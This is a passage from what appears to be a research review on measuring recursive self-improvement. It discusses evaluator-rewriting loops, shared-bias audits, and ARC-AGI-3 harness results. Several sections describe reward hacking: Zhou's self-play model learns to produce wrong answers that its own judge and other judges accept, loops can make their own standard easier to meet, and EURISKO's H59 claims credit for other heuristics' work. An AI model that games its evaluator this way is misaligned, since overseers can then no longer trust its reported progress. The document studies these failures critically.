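Tan and colleagues describe this as compounding, and the gap between the totals widened in every term. But the advantage per term fell from 2.3 points to 0.7, although as a ratio it grew from about 1.5 to 2. Neither trend shows whether the improver kept getting better, because after term 2 the two arms were working on different systems, which is the diagonal problem again. A developer who wants to claim compounding should say in advance whether they will measure the margin as a difference or a ratio, and measure it with both arms starting from the same system.

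The scheduler also has limited room to improve. Tan and colleagues estimate that the rewritten scheduler's choices fell 8.2% short of the best possible sequence in hindsight, compared with 16.5% without the rewrites. Perfect choices would therefore have gained only about 9% more. Any larger gain would have to come from changing how the individual operations work, which MetaRSI also allows.

Tan and colleagues report that six frontier models improved their own prompts and tools over three terms, with average gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. Improvements accumulated, but the runs did not compare improvers, so they don't show whether the improvement procedure itself got better.

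Two studies in the census have designs closer to the one needed to show compounding. One applied the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 to the same initial agent, and the other compared three generations of improvers on the same starting model. Later improvers did better in both studies, but neither reports that the budgets matched, and the census did not measure whether the margins grew.

A proper test would need many runs. Suppose a loop's results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a new improver has a true advantage of 2 points. A standard 5% test would need about 35 runs per improver, or 70 in all, to detect this advantage 80% of the time. To show that the next improver's advantage has grown to 3 points, researchers would need about 420 runs for each of three improvers, or some 1,270 in all. At the pace of AIDE², which took eight days for about 100 steps, running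 these one after another, at 50 steps each, would take about 14 years. If the advantage instead doubled from 2 points to 4, about 106 runs per improver would be enough.

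## Whether a loop can improve its own evaluator

A swap test is only as reliable as the evaluator that scores its results, and that evaluator has to come from outside the loop. So far, people have mostly supplied the evaluator, as in Wang's robot loop. A loop that could improve its own evaluator would need far less of this help and might keep improving at work that nobody yet knows how to score. This would be at least as strong as any other evidence that the loop had escaped the plateau.

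Evaluator improvement is also the easiest criterion to fake, because a loop that rewrites its own standard can raise its score by making the standard easier to meet. EURISKO's heuristic H59 did something similar when it assigned itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call closed loops that rewrite their own definition of "better" the most consequential kind of self-improvement, and say that they have been little studied.

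### Four ways an evaluator can change

Suppose an evaluator marks 100 solutions, of which 50 are correct. The table shows its verdicts and those of three possible replacements on the same solutions. Accuracy is the share of each evaluator's 100 verdicts that are right.

| Evaluator | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Pass rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 70% |
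| More accurate | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 55% | 85% |
| Stricter | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 30% | 70% |
| Drifted | 48 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 86% | 60% |

The solver is equally good in every row. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see a 26-point gain with the drifted evaluator and a 5-point loss with the more accurate one. The stricter evaluator catches more errors than the original, but it also rejects so many correct solutions that its accuracy is the same. It may still be the better choice if accepting a wrong solution would do serious harm.

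The fourth kind of change extends an evaluator to a new type of work, such as from school algebra to geometry proofs. The table can't show whether an extension succeeded, because all 100 solutions are from the old type of work.

Any of these changes also breaks the comparison between rounds, which Chen and colleagues call criterion drift in their census. If the evaluator changes in round 5, the scores from rounds 4 and 6 are on different scales. A fixed outside reference can show which evaluator is better, but comparing the solvers requires scoring the old and new outputs with the same evaluator.

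### The regress argument

One argument says that no closed loop could ever meet this criterion:

1. To establish that an evaluator has improved, one needs a better evaluator to compare it with.
2. A closed loop has no better evaluator than its own.
3. So a closed loop cannot establish that its evaluator has improved.

Premise 1 is too strong. Comparing two evaluators requires a check that is right about particular cases and doesn't depend on either evaluator, but the check doesn't need to be a better evaluator in general. For example, a thermometer can't make forecasts, but its readings can show which of two forecasters did better last week.

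In formal mathematics, a proof checker provides a fixed standard for measuring whether a loop has improved its evaluator. The checker tests only whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. Suppose the evaluator estimates how likely a half-finished proof is to succeed. Once the proofs are finished, researchers can use the checker's results to count how often the evaluator was wrong, then do the same for a replacement. But the checker can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving, or whether its formal statement matches the question somebody had in mind.

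Running code works the same way for a judge that reviews software. But tests cover only the behaviour their programmers thought of, so a judge that learns to predict test results will have the same gaps as the tests.

Later outcomes can settle many other cases, though sometimes only after a long wait. Cao and Yang give the example of a drug candidate, which may need years of trials. They regard this as a problem of delay, since everyone knows what success would look like. New concepts are harder because of the verifier gap. Cao and Yang note that human science keeps many seemingly useless ideas alive until some turn out to matter, and they suggest that AI systems may need a similar habit. Such a habit would postpone the need for an evaluator but not remove it, since something must eventually recognise which ideas mattered.

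The last kind of check is a small set of examples with trusted labels. *RecurSE* (2026) describes a judge that learns from a copy of itself. The judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on a list of rules, the copy scores the judge's reasoning from 0 to 4, and that score is the only reward. Human-verified examples determine when training stops, so the loop still relies on people for evidence that the training is working.

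A reference set can also limit how many times a loop replaces its evaluator. If each new evaluator must get more of the set right than the last, 100 equally weighted examples allow at most 100 replacements. Once an evaluator matches every label, the set can't show any further improvement.

Premise 2 is true of a loop that has only its own judgments, but not of one that starts with a proof checker or a labelled dataset, much as AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go. A loop that starts this way can still run without fresh external data.

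Even a loop with no outside check can find some of its evaluator's errors. If the evaluator ranks essay A above B, B above C, and C above A, at least one of those rankings is wrong. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since an evaluator that always ranks the longer essay higher is also consistent.

A loop may improve its evaluator without having any way to tell, though a developer with an outside reference could discover the improvement afterwards. So the argument doesn't rule out improvement, but it does mean that a claim of improvement can't rest on the loop's own verdicts.

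### Audits that share the loop's bias

An outside grader is a useful reference only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the loop's judge. Chen and colleagues, who conducted the census, work out how far a shared bias can distort an audit. They split the judge's error into random noise and a systematic bias b, such as a preference for long answers. The audit grader shares this bias in proportion λ, which is 0 if its errors have nothing to do with the judge's, and 1 if it is the same judge used in the same way. If the rest of the audit's error averages zero, then

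expected audited gain = expected true gain + λ × (expected growth in b)

Suppose a loop trains a model to write reports, and its judge overrates reports that sound confident. The judge gives the first model's reports 2 points too many and the final model's 12 too many, so its bias has grown by 10 points. If the real quality of the reports has risen by 3 points, the development score rises by 13, ignoring noise. An audit that shares 60% of the judge's bias (λ = 0.6) shows a gain of 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 9 points, three times the true gain. If quality had instead fallen by 3 points, the same audit would still show a gain of 3.

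A constant bias cancels out when the first and final systems are compared, so only growth in the bias matters. But a loop that keeps the changes its judge scores highly tends to make the bias grow. If each accepted change adds at least half a point of bias, 20 changes inflate the gain measured in this audit by at least 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6 points.

Fresh test tasks don't solve this problem, because the error is in the grader. A model from another company isn't always enough, since different models can share a bias. Chen and colleagues say that λ can be estimated only against a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as an executable check, an expert panel with measured agreement, or a fixed set of labelled examples. Open-ended work often has no such reference, so nobody knows how much to discount the audit.

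### Meta-Rewarding

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta and two universities, was an early attempt to train the evaluator inside the loop. It builds on Self-Rewarding, an earlier method in which a model scores its own answers and trains on its preferences. The paper argues that this soon stops working if the model's judgement doesn't improve too, so it adds a step in which the model judges its own judgements.

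The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to each prompt and gives each answer 11 separate scores out of five. Training then moves the model towards the high-scoring answers and away from the low-scoring ones. To train the model as a judge, the method has it compare pairs of its own judgements on the answer whose scores vary most. The better and worse judgements become another training example.

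Over four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday chat prompts, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-Rewarding reached 35.5% in the same setup, so training the judge seems to have added about 4 points. The paper also checked the judge against GPT-4's rankings and against human rankings of 580 answers to 190 prompts that the model had not trained on. It reports that the model became better at both judging and writing answers.

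However, the loop trained its judge only in the first two rounds, and the model had already been trained to judge using answers ranked by people. A GPT-4 model also graded AlpacaEval, so λ may be well above zero for the headline result.

A second level of judging had the same length bias as the first, and people noticed the bias both times. The judge favoured long answers, so the researchers had the loop choose the shortest answer among those with similar high scores. The step that judged the judgements also favoured long judgements, so they added another filter. According to the census, the researchers also compared settings of the length correction on the benchmark they report, so part of the gain may be a selection effect.

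### A judge that accepts more wrong answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies a case where the judge's weakness is less obvious than length. Zhou trained small Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each model answered the questions, judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer those it had accepted. The loop never had access to the correct answers, which Zhou used separately to check the models' final answers.

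After self-play, the four-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. These are averages over three runs on the full set of 1,319 test questions. A longer run of five rounds, tested on 128 questions, showed the same pattern.

The model had learned to write wrong answers that the judge would accept, and the judge itself had hardly become more lenient. When Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge mark the new answers, it accepted 89% of the wrong ones, compared with 65% of the wrong answers before training. The new wrong answers were neatly laid out and shorter on average than the old ones, so this wasn't another case of length bias. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's scores were not inflated and accuracy rose by 3 points.

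The same mistakes also fooled other judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B (larger) | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% |

About four out of five answers were wrong, so these increases account for most of the growth in each judge's bias. They imply a λ of very roughly 0.3 for Llama and 0.6 for Gemma. A developer who used Gemma to audit this loop would have seen a clear improvement even though the model hadn't improved.

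Zhou's setup exaggerates the problem on purpose by making the models answer in a format that leaves no room for reasoning, which keeps their accuracy low. The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 10 points. When the models could reason step by step, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Today's best models would have little trouble with GSM8K in any format, but a loop is most useful on work that its solver mostly gets wrong, where the possible gap is largest.

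Zhou also found that asking the judge to recompute the answer didn't help, as it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. A wrong answer then passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, and the judge's own error rate on these questions was about 7%. When Zhou used this judge to provide the training reward, it accepted no wrong answers throughout self-play.

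This is the clearest improvement in an evaluator in any of these studies, but Zhou designed it and tested it against known answers, and the loop had no part in finding it. The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem, and answers that a program can match exactly. It would help much less with an essay, or with a problem that neither the solver nor the judge can solve.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

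A loop can also search for a better evaluator, if something outside the loop decides whether the new one is better. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine in this way. Each program in its archive contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge the work, and a meta agent that can rewrite both.

The loop keeps one evaluator frozen for a stretch of the run while it develops challengers. At set points, with the interval doubling each time, it compares them all on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible values. Eight right answers out of ten count as about 53%, and 80 out of 100 count as about 73%, so a lucky start on a few examples isn't enough. After each replacement, the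 loop deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator to deal with criterion drift.

In one experiment, agents wrote and graded proofs for olympiad problems, with a set of human-graded proofs as the anchor. Iacob and colleagues then had three automated graders, one of which had developed alongside the prover, mark proofs of 20 problems. Averaged across all three graders, the loop's best prover scored 4.33 out of 7 and a hand-designed pipeline scored 4.07. Excluding the loop's own grader, the prover scored 4.03 and the pipeline scored 4.08. A version of the loop with a fixed evaluator scored 3.60. These differences are all small, given that the three-grader averages have standard errors of about 0.4.

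The difference between the graders is easier to see in the share of proofs that got full marks:

| Prover | ProofAutoGrader | Fixed-evaluator loop's grader | Red Queen's own grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed pipeline | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Red Queen prover | 40% | 45% | 60% |

The three graders gave full marks to the same share of the pipeline's proofs, but the loop's own grader gave the prover it had trained much higher marks than the other two did. A bias shared by that grader and the prover would produce this pattern. The grader might instead have recognised correct proofs that the others missed, since it agreed with human grades better than they did elsewhere. No human marked the proofs for these 20 problems, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

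There is some evidence that the graders improved. In a smaller experiment, Iacob and colleagues compared four versions of the loop on 548 proofs with human grades. The full version's grader agreed with the humans 67.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% when the loop couldn't replace its evaluator. But a control that developed its grader while a fixed evaluator guided the search reached 65.7%. The 95% intervals extend about 10 points on either side, so the improvement may not have come from replacing the evaluator.

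### A better reviewer that arrived late

DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, gives a longer record of one evaluator. The loop developed a coder together with a reviewer that decides whether to accept the coder's patches. The anchor contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected patches, and the benchmark's tests had established which were correct.

The loop replaced its reviewer 11 times, and the reviewer's anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.48. These scores are probably the cautious estimates described above rather than plain accuracy, since a reviewer that accepted everything would judge about half the patches correctly.

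Iacob and colleagues then checked whether each reviewer had also been better at judging the coder's real patches. Every reviewer before the last had accepted nearly all of them, including at least 82% of those that failed the tests. The last reviewer was stricter but also more accurate. On 337 patches that both it and an earlier reviewer had judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones and 47% of the correct ones, while its predecessors had accepted 85% and 89%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on failing patches, was 0.64, up from 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

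The loop's best coder passed 82.1% of 28 held-out tasks at low reasoning effort, and the coder from the fixed-evaluator version passed 75.0%, a difference of two tasks. The loop wrote its best coder after only the third replacement, when its reviewer was still accepting almost everything, so the good reviewer that came later cannot explain the difference.

Rising anchor scores were therefore a poor guide to how useful the reviewer was in the loop. One reason may be that the anchor patches came from other models, while the reviewer had to judge patches from a coder that kept changing. In effect, the loop was extending its evaluator to a new kind of work while improving it.

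### Stricter reviewers of research papers

The loop also wrote and reviewed research papers, and its reviewers were tested against past accept-or-reject decisions on 100 human-written papers. The version with a fixed evaluator produced a reviewer that matched 88% of those decisions, but it accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers and about 30% of the AI-written ones, and its accuracy was 80%.

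This evaluator is clearly stricter, but whether it is better at reviewing AI-written papers is unknown. It is less accurate on human-written papers, where its judgments can be checked against a reference. The argument for it is that it treats AI-written and human-written papers alike, but this is only desirable if the two are equally good, and no humans reviewed the AI-written papers. If those papers were much worse, a good reviewer would accept far fewer than 30% of them.

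Papers from the loop's best writer had an average acceptance rate of 40.5% across four automated reviewers, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator version. The gap remains without the loop's own reviewer, at about 44% against 26%. But as Zhou's experiment showed, several model judges can agree because a loop has found a weakness they share.

A fixed evaluator can also fail. In one control run, the loop kept its first reviewer throughout, and by the end that reviewer was accepting all 75 validation papers. Replacing the reviewer from time to time prevented this. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits their method. A noisy anchor lets the evaluators drift, and a good one confines them to the decisions it already contains.

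### MASS

MASS, one of the few systems in the census with a matched swap test, has no outside anchor during the loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do research tasks, improve the way it divides up the work, and judge the results. In each cycle, the model tries different teams of copies of itself and picks the team whose output it rates highest. It then trains on the best records of those teams at work, with the team instructions removed, so that it learns to organise itself without them.

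Training used only records of the model doing tasks, but the model seems to have become a better evaluator too. Its accuracy as an evaluator rose from 73% to 93% over two cycles. Its work beat the original model's in 53.9% of comparisons after the first cycle and 69.9% after the second.

The 93% measures agreement with a stronger model that took no part in the loop's choices. This is much better than letting the loop mark its own progress, but the stronger model's verdicts may be wrong. Agreement might have risen because the smaller model learned to recognise good research, or because its preferences moved closer to the stronger model's. Human grades on even a small sample would help to show which. The comparisons of research output also cover only three tasks.

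A better evaluator may not make the loop much better at improving. Lee and colleagues found that their main bottleneck was the search for better ways to divide up the work, and that evaluation mattered less. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues more generally that revising a scoring standard can change how a loop tries to improve without increasing its capacity for further improvement. To show that this capacity had increased, a developer would need a swap test between the old and new evaluators.

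### What the outside references show

In the census by Chen and colleagues, 14 of the 90 studies that call their own loop recursive self-improvement let the system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of the 14 report no fixed external reference for those changes, so we can't tell from a rising score whether the evaluator improved or drifted. Human raters would help, but they are rare. Of the 25 studies that include open-ended work, only one relied on human raters alone for its audit.

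| Loop | Outside reference | Result for the evaluator | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | Human and GPT-4 rankings | Reported as better | 2 rounds of judge training |
| Zhou's self-play | Correct answers | Accepted more wrong answers | 2 rounds, extended to 5 |
| Red Queen, code | Test results | More accurate and stricter | 11 replacements, with the useful change at the last |
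| Red Queen, proofs | Human grades | Probably more accurate | Several replacements |
| Red Queen, papers | Accept-or-reject decisions | Stricter, less accurate than the fixed-evaluator reviewer | Several replacements |
| MASS | A stronger model's verdicts | Agreement up from 73% to 93% | 2 cycles |

The Red Queen's code reviewer is the strongest case, because its reference is executable and it judged real patches from the loop. But this was one run, and most of the replacements made no visible difference to the reviewer's work. None of these loops shows an evaluator getting steadily better over many rounds.

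Longer runs would need larger reference sets. Suppose a new evaluator corrects 10% of the old one's verdicts and spoils 5%, for a net gain of 5 points. Detecting this gain 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 460 labelled examples. If the new evaluator corrects 3% and spoils 2%, detecting the gain takes about 3,900. The Red Queen's loop chose its reviewers and graders using about 100 examples in each field, so it could reliably detect only large improvements.

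A loop that uses one reference set to choose its evaluators needs a second set for the audit. In open-ended work, people could create the second set after the run by grading some of the loop's latest output without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. This would test the evaluator on the kind of work the loop now produces, which a set made before the run can't do.

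## Learning new skills with less experience

Even with a reliable evaluator, a loop may need thousands of scored attempts to learn each new kind of task. Another sign that it had escaped the plateau would be needing fewer attempts to learn each successive skill. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the best-known argument for measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

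### Chollet's definition

Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a program as good as they like at chess without making it any better at learning something else. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that also work on other things. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks.

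To make this precise, he chooses a level of skill θ that counts as solving a task, and considers the shortest program that reaches it. He then expresses three quantities as shares of that program's length:

- Priors, P: the share that the system already contains before it starts on the task.
- Experience, E: the share that reaches the system during training, counting only information that is relevant and new to it.
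- Generalisation difficulty, GD: the share that is still missing for someone who has both the starting system and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

In simplified form, the system's intelligence is the average over tasks of

ω × θ × GD / (P + E)

where ω is the value we place on the task. The full formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that learns a task only half the time gets about half the credit.

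Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of the three. It is zero when the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works on new cases, and the credit is then zero too. In Chollet's example, a program has to label numbers as true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, and the simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". This rule fails if the next number is −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

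Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. A system starts with 200 of those bits, gets 300 from practice and has to supply the other 500 by generalising. If ω and θ are both 1, it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A slower learner with the same starting knowledge has to repeat the same lessons. Chollet counts a repeated lesson as experience until the system has absorbed it, so this learner's E might be 0.8 and its score 0.5. A system that starts with the whole solution scores 0 because it doesn't need to generalise.

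Chollet offers skill-acquisition efficiency as one useful definition of intelligence among many. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in question-and-answer form, doubts that intelligence reduces to this efficiency but accepts that the efficiency is a manifestation of it. That weaker claim is enough for judging a self-improvement loop.

### Testing a loop before and after

Nobody can compute the formula for a real system, because no program can, in general, find the length of the shortest program, but the idea behind it leads to a practical test. Researchers keep a copy of the system from before the loop and another from after many rounds. They give both copies the same new tasks, written by people outside the loop, and clear each copy's memory between tasks. Then they count how many examples, actions or tokens each copy needs to reach a set score.

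Suppose two loops start from the same system, which solves 50% of each loop's own tasks and needs 40 practice attempts to reach 70% on a new kind of task.

| System | Score on the loop's own tasks | Attempts to learn a new task | New tasks learned with 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 50% | 40 | 10 |
| After loop A | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| After loop B | 50% | 10 | 40 |

Loop A's 30-point gain could hold up under a fresh audit, several reruns and a matched-budget comparison, but its system is no better prepared for new kinds of work than it was at the start. An audit of loop B on its own tasks would show no gain, although its system can now learn four times as many new skills with the same practice. Loop A is the better choice for someone who only needs the original tasks done. Loop B has more of what a system needs to keep improving, provided the number of attempts it needs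 to learn a new skill keeps falling or at least stays low. If it needs 10 attempts after 20 rounds and still needs 10 after 40, its learning may have improved only once.

A robot can likewise practise its grasps until they become more reliable without gaining anything that helps it learn the next task. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that adding data from a robot's own practice often brings modest gains that level off, and sometimes makes the robot perform worse.

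A later copy that scores 65% on a new task before any practice will reach 70% sooner than an earlier copy that starts at 20%, even if it learns no faster. Researchers should report the starting scores alongside the number of attempts. They also need a rule for tasks that a copy never learns, because comparing only the tasks that both copies learned leaves out those on which the later copy improved most.

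The amount of experience needed varies a lot from task to task, so the test also needs many tasks. If the ratio between the amounts the two copies need typically varies by a factor of three in either direction, researchers would need about 20 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a halving, and about 190 for the same chance of detecting a 20% reduction.

Of the loops discussed so far, Hyperagents comes closest to passing such a test. The paper fixed the practice at 50 iterations in a new field and compared the resulting scores, which addresses the same question as fixing a score and comparing the practice needed to reach it. The AIDE² experiment did record the steps needed to reach a given score, but on the loop's own tasks.

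### ARC-AGI from puzzles to games

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with red.

The design holds experience and priors roughly constant. Every test-taker gets the same few examples, and since each task has its own rule, memorising other tasks should not help. The tasks use no words or cultural symbols and assume only what Chollet calls Core Knowledge, which developmental psychologists think children have from very early on. It includes the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small quantities can be compared.

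In 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmarks. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts their history. The winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search over hand-written operations. In 2024, a method that trains a model further on each task's examples reached 53.5%. Commercial reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also began making rapid progress around then.

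The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but aimed for greater cognitive complexity. People take about 300 seconds on a typical task, compared with 30 on the earlier version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the new tasks as harder to generalise to. The winning entry in the 2025 competition, a small model trained on artificial puzzles, solved 24% of them.

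Success on these puzzles no longer implies that a system learns quickly. ARC Prize thinks developers may have trained models on so many similar puzzles, perhaps unintentionally, that little is left to work out during the test. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that the number 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC-AGI uses this color code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

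*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a loop could produce this result. A model writes new puzzles, solves them, checks the answers and trains on its successful reasoning, perhaps for millions of puzzles. Its ARC score would rise a lot, but as in loop A, it would need as much experience as before to learn something unrelated.

### Counting actions

The two grid benchmarks fix the amount of experience and measure skill. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, also measures how much experience a system uses. Its tasks are small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid, in which the player can press a few keys, undo a move and sometimes click. Each game has several levels that introduce and combine new mechanics. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, infer how the game works and what counts as winning, and then win.

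ARC Prize counts the actions a system takes to finish each level the first time it sees the game, and compares them with a human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level. The score for a level is

(human actions / system's actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. Later levels carry more weight, in proportion to their number.

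Suppose a game has five levels and the human baseline is 20 actions on each. A system finishes the first four in 20, 25, 40 and 50 actions and fails the last. Its level scores are 100%, 64%, 25%, 16% and 0%, and its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 64 + 3 × 25 + 4 × 16 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 24%. A benchmark that counted only completed levels would give it 80%.

An average person would probably score well below 100% on this scale. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of each game's ten testers finished it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the squared penalty and the unfinished games make it plausible.

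To make it harder to raise a score through extra training, ARC Prize keeps most of the games private and makes them differ from the public ones. The designers also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions were 1,000 lines each, a joint solution of 1,000 lines or fewer would show that the games were too similar. Developers of a loop could use the same check to compare its training tasks with the new tasks in a before-and-after test.

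When ARC-AGI-3 was released, no frontier model scored above 0.5% on its semi-private set, the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how ARC Prize ran it.

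### One model with two scores

A harness here is the software that shows a model the current state of the game and determines how much of its earlier play it can see. The standard harness is minimal and works the same way for every company's models. With it, the model keeps the visible notes it chooses to write but loses the private reasoning behind them. The provider adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

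ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private set at each setting for reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9% result is the best of six, but the other five are all above 96%, so choosing the best makes little difference. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average.

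OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Two of its staff examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts because it was playing so badly, and found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest history when the record grew long. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When the harness kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

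Chollet's definition counts against dismissing Astra's extra 37 points as memory management that has nothing to do with learning. The system in his formula includes a stored state and a procedure for updating it after each experience, so memory is part of what he measures. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and a test that made them forget it would not be a fair test of how fast they learn.

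One argument for the standard harness is that deciding what to write down is also part of learning. ARC Prize says the harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to keep in its notes. It believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra took unusually good notes, developing a compact shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves in which one line could record a sequence of changes to several moving parts.

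Each score reflects both the model and its memory system, so a fair comparison has to hold one of them fixed. Sunehag similarly argues that whether a language model "knows" something can depend on whether we mean its weights or the whole workflow around it, so researchers should choose a boundary and keep to it. On the standard harness, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score by 55 points, which is good evidence of a better model, including better note-taking. Changing Astra's harness added 37 points, which is evidence of a better memory system. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison between 7.8% and 99.9% changes both the model and the harness.

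Extra reasoning did not make up for poor memory either. Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the standard harness at maximum effort.

A harness built for particular games doesn't deserve this credit. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness, which contained strategies for some games but not others. The adapter's features are general, and they worked across the whole hidden set. According to The Decoder, Chollet makes the same distinction, accepting general settings that any customer can use and rejecting harnesses made for the benchmark.

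For a claim about self-improvement, who made the change matters more. If a loop had examined its own failures, found that it was forgetting its reasoning and fixed the problem, the 25 points on the public games would have been its own achievement. Instead, two people read the logs and turned on two settings, which is close to what Lenat did in the mornings with EURISKO.

### Rising scores without a loop

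The scores of OpenAI's models on ARC Prize's minimal interface rose from 0.2% to 62.7% in about six months. If we take the scores at face value, successive models needed much less experience to learn an unfamiliar game. This disproves any claim that today's methods can't produce faster learners. It isn't evidence that a self-improvement loop produced them, because people built each one, with more computing power and new training data each time. No published comparison separates these causes.

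Some of the rise may also come from familiarity with this type of game. Models could have trained on the public games or on imitations of them, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the grid puzzles. The semi-private games give some protection, but ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of leaks because it sends them through companies' servers. It keeps another 55 games fully private for its competition, and a result on those would be stronger evidence. A before-and-after test on new tasks in a completely different format would be stronger still.

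ARC Prize's action counts also leave out internal reasoning, so a system could consider thousands of possible moves before making one. Humans still cost far less. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Chollet mentions computing, time, energy and risk as other resources that a definition could include, and a loop that uses little of one may use a lot of another.

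ARC-AGI-3 scores are now nearly useless for tracking further progress. Researchers could still compare raw action counts until systems approach the fewest moves a level allows, but the results cast some doubt on how finely those counts distinguish between learners. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games with many more actions than people need. Instead, the results were closer to all or nothing, because a model that understands a game's mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it is considering how future benchmarks could test recursive self-improvement.

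### Efficiency that developers can buy

Chollet's objection to measuring intelligence by skill seems to apply to learning speed too. A developer could pretrain a model on a million kinds of game and then point out how quickly it learns the next one.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without a reasoning phase still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of rapid growth in pretraining, so pretraining alone had not improved their efficiency much on that benchmark. But Gemini's knowledge of the colour code suggests that targeted training can improve it somewhat.

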